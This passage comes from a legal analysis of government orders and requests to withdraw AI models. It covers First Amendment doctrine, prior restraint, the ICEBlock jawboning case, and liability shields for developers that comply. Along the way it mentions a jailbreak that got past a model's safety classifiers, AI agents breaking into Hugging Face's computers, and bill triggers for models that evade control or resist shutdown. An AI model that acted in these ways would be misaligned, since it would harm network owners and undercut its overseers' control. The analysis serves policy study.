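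Conway's ruling left open whether the First Amendment applies, so Tech Justice Law Project, which favours the plaintiff, overstated the ruling when it took it to mean that the amendment does not apply. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the case later settled without a definitive answer. He thinks many chatbot outputs are protected.

The main argument against First Amendment protection is that no human intends what a chatbot writes. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, made this argument to the court in *Garcia*, reasoning that the model generates text by statistical methods. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) details two answers that developers can give.

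One objection is that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of the laws' applications. But the majority also said that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the result, doubted that this reasoning would hold if a company left the choices to an AI tool.

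The argument that a model's outputs express its developer's editorial judgement helps the developer least after a jailbreak. Anthropic had trained classifiers to stop Fable 5 from answering dangerous requests, so it could hardly claim that an answer that got past them expressed its editorial judgement. It could still claim that a full shutdown suppressed all the replies it did want Fable 5 to give.

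The other answer is that users have a right to receive information whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only if the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, so it did not have to decide whether the foreign senders had any. By the same reasoning, a student who asks Claude about the French Revolution could have a right to the answer even if Claude has no speech rights.

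Courts also have a practical reason to grant some protection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warns that without it the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. The free-speech group FIRE makes a similar point in *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). A future court will therefore probably hold that the First Amendment covers at least ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Such a ruling would not protect every reply, because laws against fraud and threats also apply to speech.

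In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to suspend one man's ChatGPT account for about three weeks because he had allegedly used it to stalk his former girlfriend. Gadget Review's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* reports that the judge did so without any First Amendment analysis. The case suggests that an order blocking a single user is easy to obtain, but it does not settle how the First Amendment applies to AI outputs in general.

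### Model, outputs or nationality

If a model's outputs are speech, how closely a court reviews a restriction on them depends on the government's purpose. A rule that singles out speech for its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. A rule with another purpose that happens to limit speech faces intermediate scrutiny, which means the government must have an important reason and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government often meets this second standard, but it usually loses under strict scrutiny.

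Forcing a developer to withdraw a whole model because of what it can do is the easiest measure to defend, since the government can describe it as regulating conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop because customers used it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that this did not call for First Amendment scrutiny, since prostitution has no expressive element and the owner could sell the same books elsewhere. The government could make a similar argument about a model whose agents break into computer networks. It would add that the developer can still offer other models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.8 in June.

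This defence weakens when the danger comes from what the model tells people. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court ruled that officials could not use a nuisance law to shut down a newspaper because of its articles. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government applied a law against supporting terrorist groups to people who wanted to teach one such group about international law, and argued that this teaching was conduct. The Court held that the law restricted those people because of what they wanted to say, but upheld it under a demanding test.

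The July attack on Hugging Face is close to *Arcara*, because OpenAI's agents broke into computers and the harm did not depend on anyone reading what they wrote. A model that explains how to make a pathogen is closer to *Humanitarian Law Project*. The Fable 5 jailbreak falls in between, because the model wrote code that someone would still have had to use in an attack.

The conduct defence also weakens if a shutdown is much broader than the danger. Most people who lost access to Fable 5 were not trying to hack anything. The defence fails if officials' real motive is to punish the developer. In August 2026 a federal judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, so a court would not find a claim of retaliation far-fetched.

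Banning a class of outputs affects fewer users than removing a whole model, but it is harder to defend because officials have to define the class by its content. A ban on step-by-step instructions for releasing nerve gas might survive strict scrutiny, or a court might treat such instructions as part of a crime. Courts would almost certainly strike down a ban on "misleading" answers about vaccines.

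Officials have an incentive to order a full shutdown because it looks more neutral than a filter on one subject, even though it does more damage if they are wrong. They can partly avoid this problem by restricting functions instead of subjects. If a model is attacking networks, for example, an order could disconnect it from the internet and stop it running code without blocking discussion of hacking.

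First Amendment objections to limiting access by nationality depend on who is affected. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a French user in Paris could not bring a claim. Foreigners living in the United States do have free-speech rights, which makes a rule that covers a French engineer in San Francisco harder to defend. Americans may also object that they can no longer use the service with foreign colleagues. The strongest claim would come from Americans who lost access only because the developer could not check users' nationality.

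### Can the government justify a withdrawal?

The most helpful precedent for the government is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law that would cut TikTok off from American app stores and hosting services unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about China collecting data on 170 million Americans was unrelated to the content of their videos. The Court unanimously upheld the law as applied to TikTok and its users.

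A judge reviewing a withdrawal order would probably defer similarly to officials' predictions about national security. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and several of its reasons would not apply to a sudden order against an American developer. Congress had investigated TikTok for years, and the law gave the owner 270 days to sell the app and keep it running. The Court also decided the case without relying on classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. If the government's best argument for withdrawing a model was secret NSA evidence, that could be a serious problem.

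The government would face a much heavier burden if the court regarded the order as a prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying such a restraint. The newspapers would have lost without the votes of Justices Potter Stewart and Byron White, who thought the government had to prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Officials can seldom be that certain about how criminals will use a model.

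A closer parallel involved technical information. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, because he thought the danger was grave enough to justify a prior restraint. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A developer could cite this case to argue that withdrawing a model achieves little if weaker models still on sale give the same answers.

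### Prior restraint and prompt court review

A withdrawal order fits the usual definition of a prior restraint because it forbids replies the model has not yet given. Whether a court would treat it as one depends largely on whether the order targets content. The court probably would if the government is stopping answers it considers dangerous, as in *Near*, but probably wouldn't if the government is closing a dangerous tool, as in *Arcara*.

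Even a justified restraint on speech may need procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required a censorship board's approval before a cinema could show a film. It held that a censor must, within a short, fixed time, either approve a film or go to court and prove that the film is not protected speech. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo, and the court must decide promptly.

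The meaning of "prompt" varies. In a 1971 case about imported obscene pictures, the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to go to court and judges another 60 days to decide. A mistaken withdrawal lasting all 74 days would cost about $1.6bn at the earlier rate of $22m a day. A developer would argue that courts should move much faster when millions of people have lost access.

The government can avoid most of these requirements if its order is content-neutral. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that *Freedman* does not apply to a content-neutral permit system for events in parks. Officials still need clear standards, and applicants must be able to challenge a refusal in court. So even if a judge treated a withdrawal order as a regulation of conduct, it would be vulnerable to challenge if it did not rest on a published standard.

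### When a request becomes coercion

A developer that agrees to a government request to withdraw a model has no order to challenge. But the government cannot avoid the First Amendment by getting a private company to suppress speech for it.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done about the lists. The Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, because people take veiled threats from officials seriously.

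*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) gives the modern test for government coercion. The association claimed that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because she opposed its views on guns, and had offered to overlook other violations if an insurer cooperated. The Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, people could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company saw a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

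Officials may still try to persuade developers, and they may enforce valid laws. If a model was illegally helping its users break into banks, a warning that prosecutors might act would not be unconstitutional merely because it frightened the developer.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes it hard for people other than the company to sue. Two states and several social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they could not seek an injunction. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts, and the plaintiffs could not tie their injuries to particular officials or show that the pressure was likely to affect them again. The Court therefore did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone.

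### The removal of ICEBlock

ICEBlock was an iPhone app for reporting sightings of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. On 2 October 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that officials had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that Apple had done so, according to EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026). AppleInsider's *ICE monitoring app takedowns violated the First Amendment* reports that Apple told developers of such apps it had information from law enforcement about violations of its rule against defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content.

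The app's creator, Joshua Aaron, sued Bondi and other officials in Washington on 8 December. Calvert (2026), in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*, thought another case of this kind was inevitable after *Vullo* and *Murthy*. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost because they could not adequately link the removal of their content to government pressure. Aaron has unusually good evidence of that link because Bondi publicly took credit for the app's removal.

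The government has asked Judge Dabney Friedrich to dismiss the case, arguing that Apple had its own reasons for moderating apps and that no official said anything that could reasonably be taken as a threat, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. The Justice Department also says Aaron has offered only conclusory claims about what Bondi told Apple, according to MediaPost's *Trump Admin Battles ICEBlock Creator Over App Store Ouster*. That is a real gap in his case because *Vullo* requires a threat, and not every demand includes one.

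Aaron also says officials threatened him personally. After four of them publicly warned that he was under investigation, he dropped plans for an Android version, changed his travel and began using encrypted communications.

A similar case has gone better for the plaintiffs. In April 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso in Illinois granted a preliminary injunction to the company behind Eyes Up, another app Apple had removed, and to a woman whose Facebook group about ICE sightings had disappeared. The Indiana Lawyer reported that he found they were likely to win their First Amendment claim. According to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Blocks Government Pressure on Apple and Facebook*, he cited *Vullo* and regarded posts by Bondi and Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, as thinly veiled threats. His ruling does not bind Friedrich, but it shows that a judge can infer a threat from public statements.

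A developer that needs its model back online within a month can't rely on an ordinary jawboning lawsuit. Friedrich had not ruled on the government's motion by 16 November 2026, more than 13 months after Apple removed ICEBlock, while Anthropic got Fable 5 back in about 18 days by negotiating. However, the Illinois injunction shows that a plaintiff can sometimes get relief before a full trial.

### Applying the coercion test to the two AI requests

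Officials made a request before each of the best-known American restrictions of 2026. The public evidence of coercion is stronger for Fable 5 than for GPT-5.6.

| What courts consider | ICEBlock | Request to withdraw Fable 5 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Bondi called it a demand | A 90-minute deadline, by Anthropic's side's account | Apparently cooperative |
| Power over the company | The Justice Department can investigate and sue Apple | Commerce can impose export controls | Commerce had just imposed them on a rival |
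| Did the company see a threat? | Unclear, but it complied the same day | Probably, but it refused | Unclear, and OpenAI's chief executive praised the officials |
| Mention of consequences | In dispute | Licensing restrictions, reportedly | None reported |

The Fable 5 request looks coercive, but Anthropic refused it, so the later export-control order caused the harm. Officials could also say they had warned the company about a lawful power they were ready to use, but that defence depends on the order being lawful.

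A coercion claim over GPT-5.6 would be weak on the public evidence. OpenAI gave the limits of its safety tests as its own reason for a phased release, and it also wanted good relations with the administration. A customer who had to wait 13 days for the model would therefore struggle, like the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, to show that officials caused the delay. OpenAI could do so more easily, but it has shown no wish to sue.

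If private messages revealed a threat, the GPT-5.6 arrangement could look worse under the First Amendment than a formal order, because officials commented on a customer list without published criteria or any right of appeal. Courts are especially suspicious when officials have no clear standards for deciding who may speak or receive speech, because outsiders cannot tell whether the officials are showing favouritism.

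### The Fable 5 letter and a Kill Switch Act order

The June letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted access by nationality but in effect forced a full shutdown. The government could defend the letter as a neutral attempt to keep a hacking tool from foreign adversaries, and a court would probably then apply intermediate scrutiny. The government's main difficulty would be the letter's breadth. Officials eventually accepted a new filter along with Anthropic's other fixes, so a judge might well conclude that a much narrower restriction would have worked from the start.

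The procedure was worse, because the letter gave no reasons and no end date, and the government never asked a court to approve it. If a judge treated the letter as a content restriction, it would almost certainly fail the *Freedman* test. Even if the judge treated it as a neutral rule, it might be vulnerable, because the cited regulation on military intelligence gave no standard for cutting off ordinary users everywhere.

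Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the letter, relied at least partly on laws that reflect free-speech principles. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the company invoked the exemption for informational materials in emergency economic law. The export regulations contain a related exception for software that is already widely available, which the essay calls a plausible way out for Anthropic. But that exception fits a hosted model poorly because users receive the model's answers, not the software itself.

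Legion also anticipated the problem in *Murthy*, writing that Anthropic "took no independent action" to restrict Legion's access, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. That should have been easy to prove, since Anthropic had publicly opposed the order. But Legion dropped its case when Fable 5 returned, so no court ruled on this.

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge. The bill's triggers concern large-scale harm and systems that evade control, and they don't depend on the subject or viewpoint of any speech. Orders would also have to be proportionate to the incident. A court would probably treat an order against a model that had resisted shutdown as regulating conduct rather than speech.

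The text before the U.S. House of Representatives could allow restrictions on content in one way. Companies would have to be able to suspend any "use pattern" that the homeland security secretary identifies as risking a violation of law or of their own terms of service, and an emergency order could require them to do so. A secretary could define a pattern by subject, such as questions about avoiding immigration officers. The secretary could do this only after a covered incident, and a court would surely ask how those questions were related to the incident.

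The bill's procedure would also fail *Freedman* if that test applied. The company would have to go to court itself while obeying the order, and the judges would have no deadline. The FRONTIER Act is better in that its orders expire, but the developer would still have to start the lawsuit. The Act would let a developer bring a constitutional claim during the first 45 days, which may be essential to the Act's survival.

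### Drafting a statute that could survive

Several features would make a withdrawal power easier to defend without preventing officials from acting within hours:

- A trigger based on what a model does or can do, such as breaking into networks unaided. Congress should avoid vague terms like "harmful information", which invite officials to judge content.
- A duty to use the narrowest measure that would work, and to explain in writing why blocking an account or disabling a function would not be enough.
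- An express ban on acting because of a developer's public statements or the opinions its model expresses. This would not stop a dishonest official, but it would help a court examine the official's motive.
- The time limit suggested earlier, under which an order lapses unless a judge approves it within about three days. The government should have to prove its case, and any order the judge approves should have an expiry date.
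- A secure way for the developer's lawyers to see classified evidence, so that they can point out technical mistakes.
- A right for American customers to challenge an order when the developer would rather stay on good terms with the government.
- A written record of every withdrawal request, stating that the company may refuse without penalty and publishing the request once it is safe to do so.

A record of requests would help a court tell persuasion from a threat, which is where Aaron's case is weakest. It would not make officials less powerful, though, and a nervous company might still give in.

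## Liability shields for developers that comply

A developer that withdraws a model to satisfy the government may be sued by people who needed it. An order gives the developer a good defense to most of these lawsuits, but a request often doesn't. A company that cooperates early can therefore be more exposed to liability than one that waits for an order.

### Who might sue

Business customers have the most obvious claim because they pay for access. They may seek compensation for lost service, the cost of switching to another model, and lost profits. Companies that rely on those customers but have no contract with the developer would struggle to win damages, because American courts seldom award them for purely financial losses caused by negligence.

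People who are injured when a system that relies on the withdrawn model fails could sue both the organisation that ran the system and the developer. They never agreed to the developer's contract terms, so those terms do not limit their claims. But they would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and that the withdrawal caused the injury. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026), the lawyer Nikki Bhargava calls causation "very complicated" when a model, a customer's data and the customer's own management all played a part. She was discussing harm from a running model, but a sudden withdrawal raises the same difficulty.

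Shareholders might claim that directors gave up revenue by agreeing to a baseless request. Such claims would usually fail, because courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on reasonable information. Directors who knowingly break the law get no such deference, so refusing an order is riskier for them than obeying it. Investors would have a better claim if the company had misled them, for example by describing a withdrawal as maintenance when officials had demanded it.

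### What the contract says

Contracts for cloud services typically exclude lost profits and cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees. Many also let the provider suspend service to comply with the law or deal with a security risk. Force majeure clauses, which excuse failures caused by events outside a company's control, often list acts of government among those events.

If the government orders a withdrawal, the developer can rely on any clause in its customer contract about complying with the law. Even without such a clause, contract law generally excuses a company that could keep its promise only by disobeying the government. If the government only requests it, the customer can argue that nobody forced the developer to withdraw the model.

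The developer could then point to the security clause, but only if it believed there was a security risk. If Anthropic had taken Fable 5 down when officials phoned, customers could have quoted in court its opinion that the jailbreak was minor. An order is also easier to prove than a phone call, which may leave no record of what officials said or how hard they pressed.

### Late airliners and section 707

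The Defense Production Act contains the best-known American shield. Section 707, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, protects companies from damages and penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This would be useful to an AI developer because a court would probably reject an order under the Act to withdraw a whole model.

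The wording covers orders but does not mention requests. *Protection against claims* (1984), a Commerce Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, extends the shield to compliance with "an official action", which still suggests something more formal than an informal request.

The main case on informal pressure is *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), decided by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Eastern had ordered nearly 100 jets for about half a billion dollars. Ninety arrived an average of 80 days late, and a jury awarded the airline about $24.6m. McDonnell Douglas blamed the Vietnam War, because its suppliers had put military orders first.

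The government had rarely ordered them to do so. Civilian and military aircraft had the same official priority, but by the end of 1965 urgent military orders had grown so much that the Defense Department sought to remove the civilian rating. The industry objected, so the department dropped the idea in return for an informal understanding that urgent military orders would come first. Officials told companies that if they resisted, a formal directive would follow. Pratt & Whitney, which made the engines, cooperated to protect the civilian rating.

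The trial judge let the jury excuse only delays caused by formal written orders. The Fifth Circuit disagreed and ordered a new trial. It held that the informal policy was an act of government under the contracts and also an "order" under section 707. The deciding question was whether officials had actually coerced the companies. Resistance would have been futile because the same officials could have issued binding directives. The court also worried that a narrow reading would lead companies to demand formal paperwork in an emergency.

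The manufacturer could still lose. A new jury had to decide which delays the policy had caused, and Eastern blamed the delays on mismanagement.

A developer could use this reasoning after a withdrawal request backed by a threat, such as the one over Fable 5. But section 707 would apply only if officials were acting under the Defense Production Act. In June they used export-control law, which appears to have no comparable shield. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does protect people who follow its directions in good faith. Without a statutory shield, the developer would have to rely on its contract.

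This reasoning also gives developers an incentive to describe requests as threats. OpenAI's chief executive praised the officials who asked the company to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI gave its own safety reasons for the limits. Both statements would make it harder for the company to argue later that it had no choice.

The court in *Eastern* held that a general phrase such as "causes beyond seller's control" normally excuses only events that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. An event the contract names is an excuse even if it was foreseeable. After June 2026, a developer can hardly call a government order or request to withdraw a model unforeseeable, so its contracts should name both.

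### Agent Orange and the cost of complying

A shield gives a company a defence in court but does not oblige the government to pay its costs. In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to reimburse makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the American military sprayed in Vietnam.

Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson made Agent Orange between 1964 and 1968 under Defense Production Act contracts. The military dictated the formula, and Thompson faced civil and criminal fines if it refused. In the late 1970s, veterans began suing nine manufacturers over illnesses they attributed to dioxin, a toxic by-product. The companies settled for $180m in May 1984, hours before the trial. Hercules paid about $18.8m and Thompson about $3.1m, and together they spent over $9m on lawyers.

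They asked the government to reimburse them and lost 6–2 in the U.S. Supreme Court. Their contracts did not expressly promise reimbursement, and the Court refused to infer such a promise from the compulsion or from section 707. It noted that federal law bars officials from promising money that Congress has not provided. An official who promises a developer by phone that the government will cover its losses therefore probably cannot make that promise binding.

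The companies might have owed the veterans nothing at trial. Nearly 300 veterans who stayed out of the settlement lost their cases because courts protected manufacturers that had followed government specifications. But in 1984 the companies could not be sure this defence would succeed. Proving even a good defence costs money, so a shield is worth more if it ends a case at the start.

The lower appeals court had also read section 707 narrowly, as a defence only against claims by customers whose orders the government had displaced. On that reading, the section would protect a developer if a hospital sued over a service the developer had cut off, but not if the hospital's injured patient sued.

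### Shields for voluntary help

Congress has sometimes protected companies that acted without an order. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, telephone companies helped the government conduct surveillance without warrants, and customers sued them. A July 2008 law gave the companies retroactive immunity. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for implementing statutory defenses*, a court must promptly dismiss such a case if the attorney general certifies that the company's help met one of the law's conditions. For the earlier surveillance, a written request could be enough if it said that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. The attorney general could also certify that a company had not helped, so a dismissal did not reveal whether the company had helped.

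Supporters said immunity was needed to secure private cooperation in intelligence work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008*. Opponents said it undermined penalties meant to deter unlawful surveillance. A federal appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011. Qwest, a telephone company, reportedly refused to hand over customers' calling records without a court order, but gained little from being cautious.

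The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies advance protection from lawsuits over sharing technical details of a cyber threat. To qualify, a company must share the details in the way the law prescribes and first remove personal information it knows to be irrelevant to the threat. Sharing is voluntary, and companies incur no liability for declining.

A jailbreak could qualify as a threat under the Act, which defines threats to include methods of defeating a security control. But the Act generally protects sharing with the government only through designated channels, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the treasury secretary about the Fable 5 jailbreak directly. The Act would not have protected Anthropic from liability for cutting off its customers in response, because it covers sharing information, not withdrawing a model. It also lapsed for about six weeks in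 late 2025, so companies cannot assume it will be in force when they need it.

| Precedent | Requests | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Section 707, as written | Not mentioned | Protected, even if later invalid |
| *Eastern Air Lines* (1976) | Protected if officials really coerced the company | Protected |
| *Hercules* (1996) | Not at issue | No reimbursement without an express promise |
| Surveillance law (2008) | Protected for past help if written and said to be lawful | Protected |
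| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Protects voluntary sharing of information | Creates no power to order it |

### What the bills and California law offer

The AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. House of Representatives contains no liability shield. The bill would require officials writing the detailed rules to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier model. Those provisions could prevent some injuries, but they could also help an injured person argue that the developer should have had a backup ready.

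The version of the FRONTIER Act before the US House of Representatives would shield only the independent organisations that check the largest developers' safety measures. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, they could not be sued over the losses, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. A developer that obeyed an emergency order would get no similar protection from lawsuits by its customers.

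FRONTIER could also weaken a developer's defence after a request. A customer could cite the bill's exclusivity clause to argue that the developer gave in to a demand with no legal force. The developer could answer that the commerce secretary had the power to issue a proper order, which is roughly the argument that succeeded in *Eastern*.

California's law on safety frameworks, in force since January 2026, does not shield a developer that withdraws a model at a government's request. Another California law that took effect that month stops developers from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. Developers can still raise other defences, including that something else caused the harm.

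### A hospital loses its model at night

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to read test results and alert nurses to patients who may have a dangerous infection. At 1 a.m., officials tell the developer that criminals are using the model to attack banks, and the developer withdraws it at 2 a.m. The alerts stop, the night staff do not notice for three hours, and a patient suffers permanent injuries.

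The hospital pays the patient $2m and tries to recover the money from the developer. Their contract caps damages at a year's fees, and the hospital pays $20,000 a month for the model, so it can recover at most $240,000. The patient could also sue the developer directly, and the cap would not apply to that claim.

| Claim | After a request | After an order |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital against developer | Depends on the contract and how hard officials pressed | Weak, if the order required an immediate cut-off |
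| Patient against hospital | Possible, if the hospital had no adequate backup | The same |
| Patient against developer | Possible, but duty and causation are hard to prove | Weaker, unless the developer carried out the order carelessly |
| Shareholders against directors | Weak | Very weak |

An order protects the developer only for actions the order requires. If officials gave the developer until six in the morning but it cut off the hospital at two because that was simpler, the order did not cause the four hours of lost alerts. Failing to send a warning could also be the developer's own mistake. The Kill Switch Act would require the developer to notify users as far as practicable, so an automatic message to the ward would help the patient and serve as evidence that the developer gave notice.

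A better order would leave the hospital connected for a few hours. FRONTIER would allow this, because its orders can be limited to particular users or purposes. If the government only made a request, the developer could negotiate the same exception.

The patient would have little chance of winning a lawsuit against the government. The United States allows some lawsuits over officials' carelessness, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement, and a decision to withdraw a dangerous model probably involves such judgement. The hospital's insurer may end up paying, although neither the hospital nor the insurer chose to switch off the model.

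### Would a shield make developers act faster?

The case for a shield is that fear of lawsuits makes developers slower to withdraw a dangerous model. In the earlier example, withdrawing voluntarily cost a developer $200m and obeying an order cost $400m, so it should agree to a request if it thought a refusal was more than 50% likely to lead to an order. If lawsuits added $60m to the cost of withdrawing voluntarily but nothing to the cost of obeying an order, it should agree only if that likelihood was above 65%. A shield for developers that comply with requests would bring the threshold back to 50%.

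There is little evidence that lawsuits have had this effect on AI developers. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 because it thought the danger was minor, and none of the main accounts mentions fear of being sued by customers. Legion LegalTech, the customer that went to court over the withdrawal, sued over the government's order. The suppliers in *Eastern* also cooperated years before a court ruled that they were protected. Lawsuits may matter more to a developer with many hospitals or banks among its customers, or to one that is about to sell shares.

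The case against a shield is that it leaves the loss with customers and injured people, who had no say in the decision. A shield does not reduce the total loss from a mistaken withdrawal. It also gives a developer less reason to check whether officials have their facts right.

Even without the threat of lawsuits, a developer has reason to be careful about withdrawing its flagship model, because it will lose a great deal of revenue. A liability shield is more worrying when officials want the developer to cut off one customer, as Anthropic quickly agreed to do with a telecommunications company before the Fable 5 dispute. Losing one account costs a developer little, so the chance that the customer will sue may be its main reason to check the evidence. Officials who wanted to punish a critic would probably ask for this kind of withdrawal.

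The formula for expected loss gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose a broad shield raises compliance with well-founded requests from 80% to 85%, and compliance with mistaken ones from 30% to 50%. If a dangerous model does $10m of harm an hour, the shield raises the expected loss from $128m to $156m. At $100m an hour, the shield lowers it from $740m to $660m. With these invented figures, a broad shield reduces the expected loss only when a dangerous model does more than about $33m of harm an hour.

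### Narrower protection, compensation and contract clauses

Congress could limit protection to companies that comply in good faith, but it would have to define good faith carefully. If good faith meant believing that the model was dangerous, Anthropic would have lost protection by honestly disagreeing with officials, while a company that asked no questions might have kept it. A better test would be whether the developer reasonably believed the request was genuine and lawful, asked for the evidence, and kept a record of the answer.

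The request should be in writing, as the 2008 law required, and the protection could expire after three days unless an order followed. The developer should also have to warn users and offer a replacement where it can. This duty could follow the Defense Production Act, which gives a defence to a company that breaks a contract mainly because of emergency action under an approved voluntary agreement, but still requires it to limit the customer's losses as far as possible. That defence does not affect injured people's claims.

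If such conditions raised compliance with mistaken requests only from 30% to 35%, with the same improvement for well-founded ones, the shield would be worthwhile once harm exceeded about $8m an hour, instead of $33m.

Government compensation would deal with the losses directly. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for poultry it has destroyed to stop bird flu, partly so that they report outbreaks promptly, and it can refuse larger farms that lack a biosecurity plan. Congress could pay customers for a mistaken withdrawal and exclude developers that had neglected their safeguards. Someone independent would have to decide which withdrawals were mistaken. Compensation of about $22m a day would give officials a strong reason to review an order quickly, but it might also make them hesitate to issue a justified one. They would be more likely to hesitate if the money came from their own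 agency's budget, so a separate fund would be safer.

Developers and customers could adopt standard contract clauses without waiting for Congress. Bhargava told TechTarget that some companies already ask AI suppliers for the ability to shut a system down. The same contracts could specify who may authorise a shutdown the government wants, how much warning critical users get, which older model replaces the withdrawn one, and whether the customer gets its fees back. The hospital would benefit more from a tested replacement that took over at two in the morning than from the right to recover $240,000.
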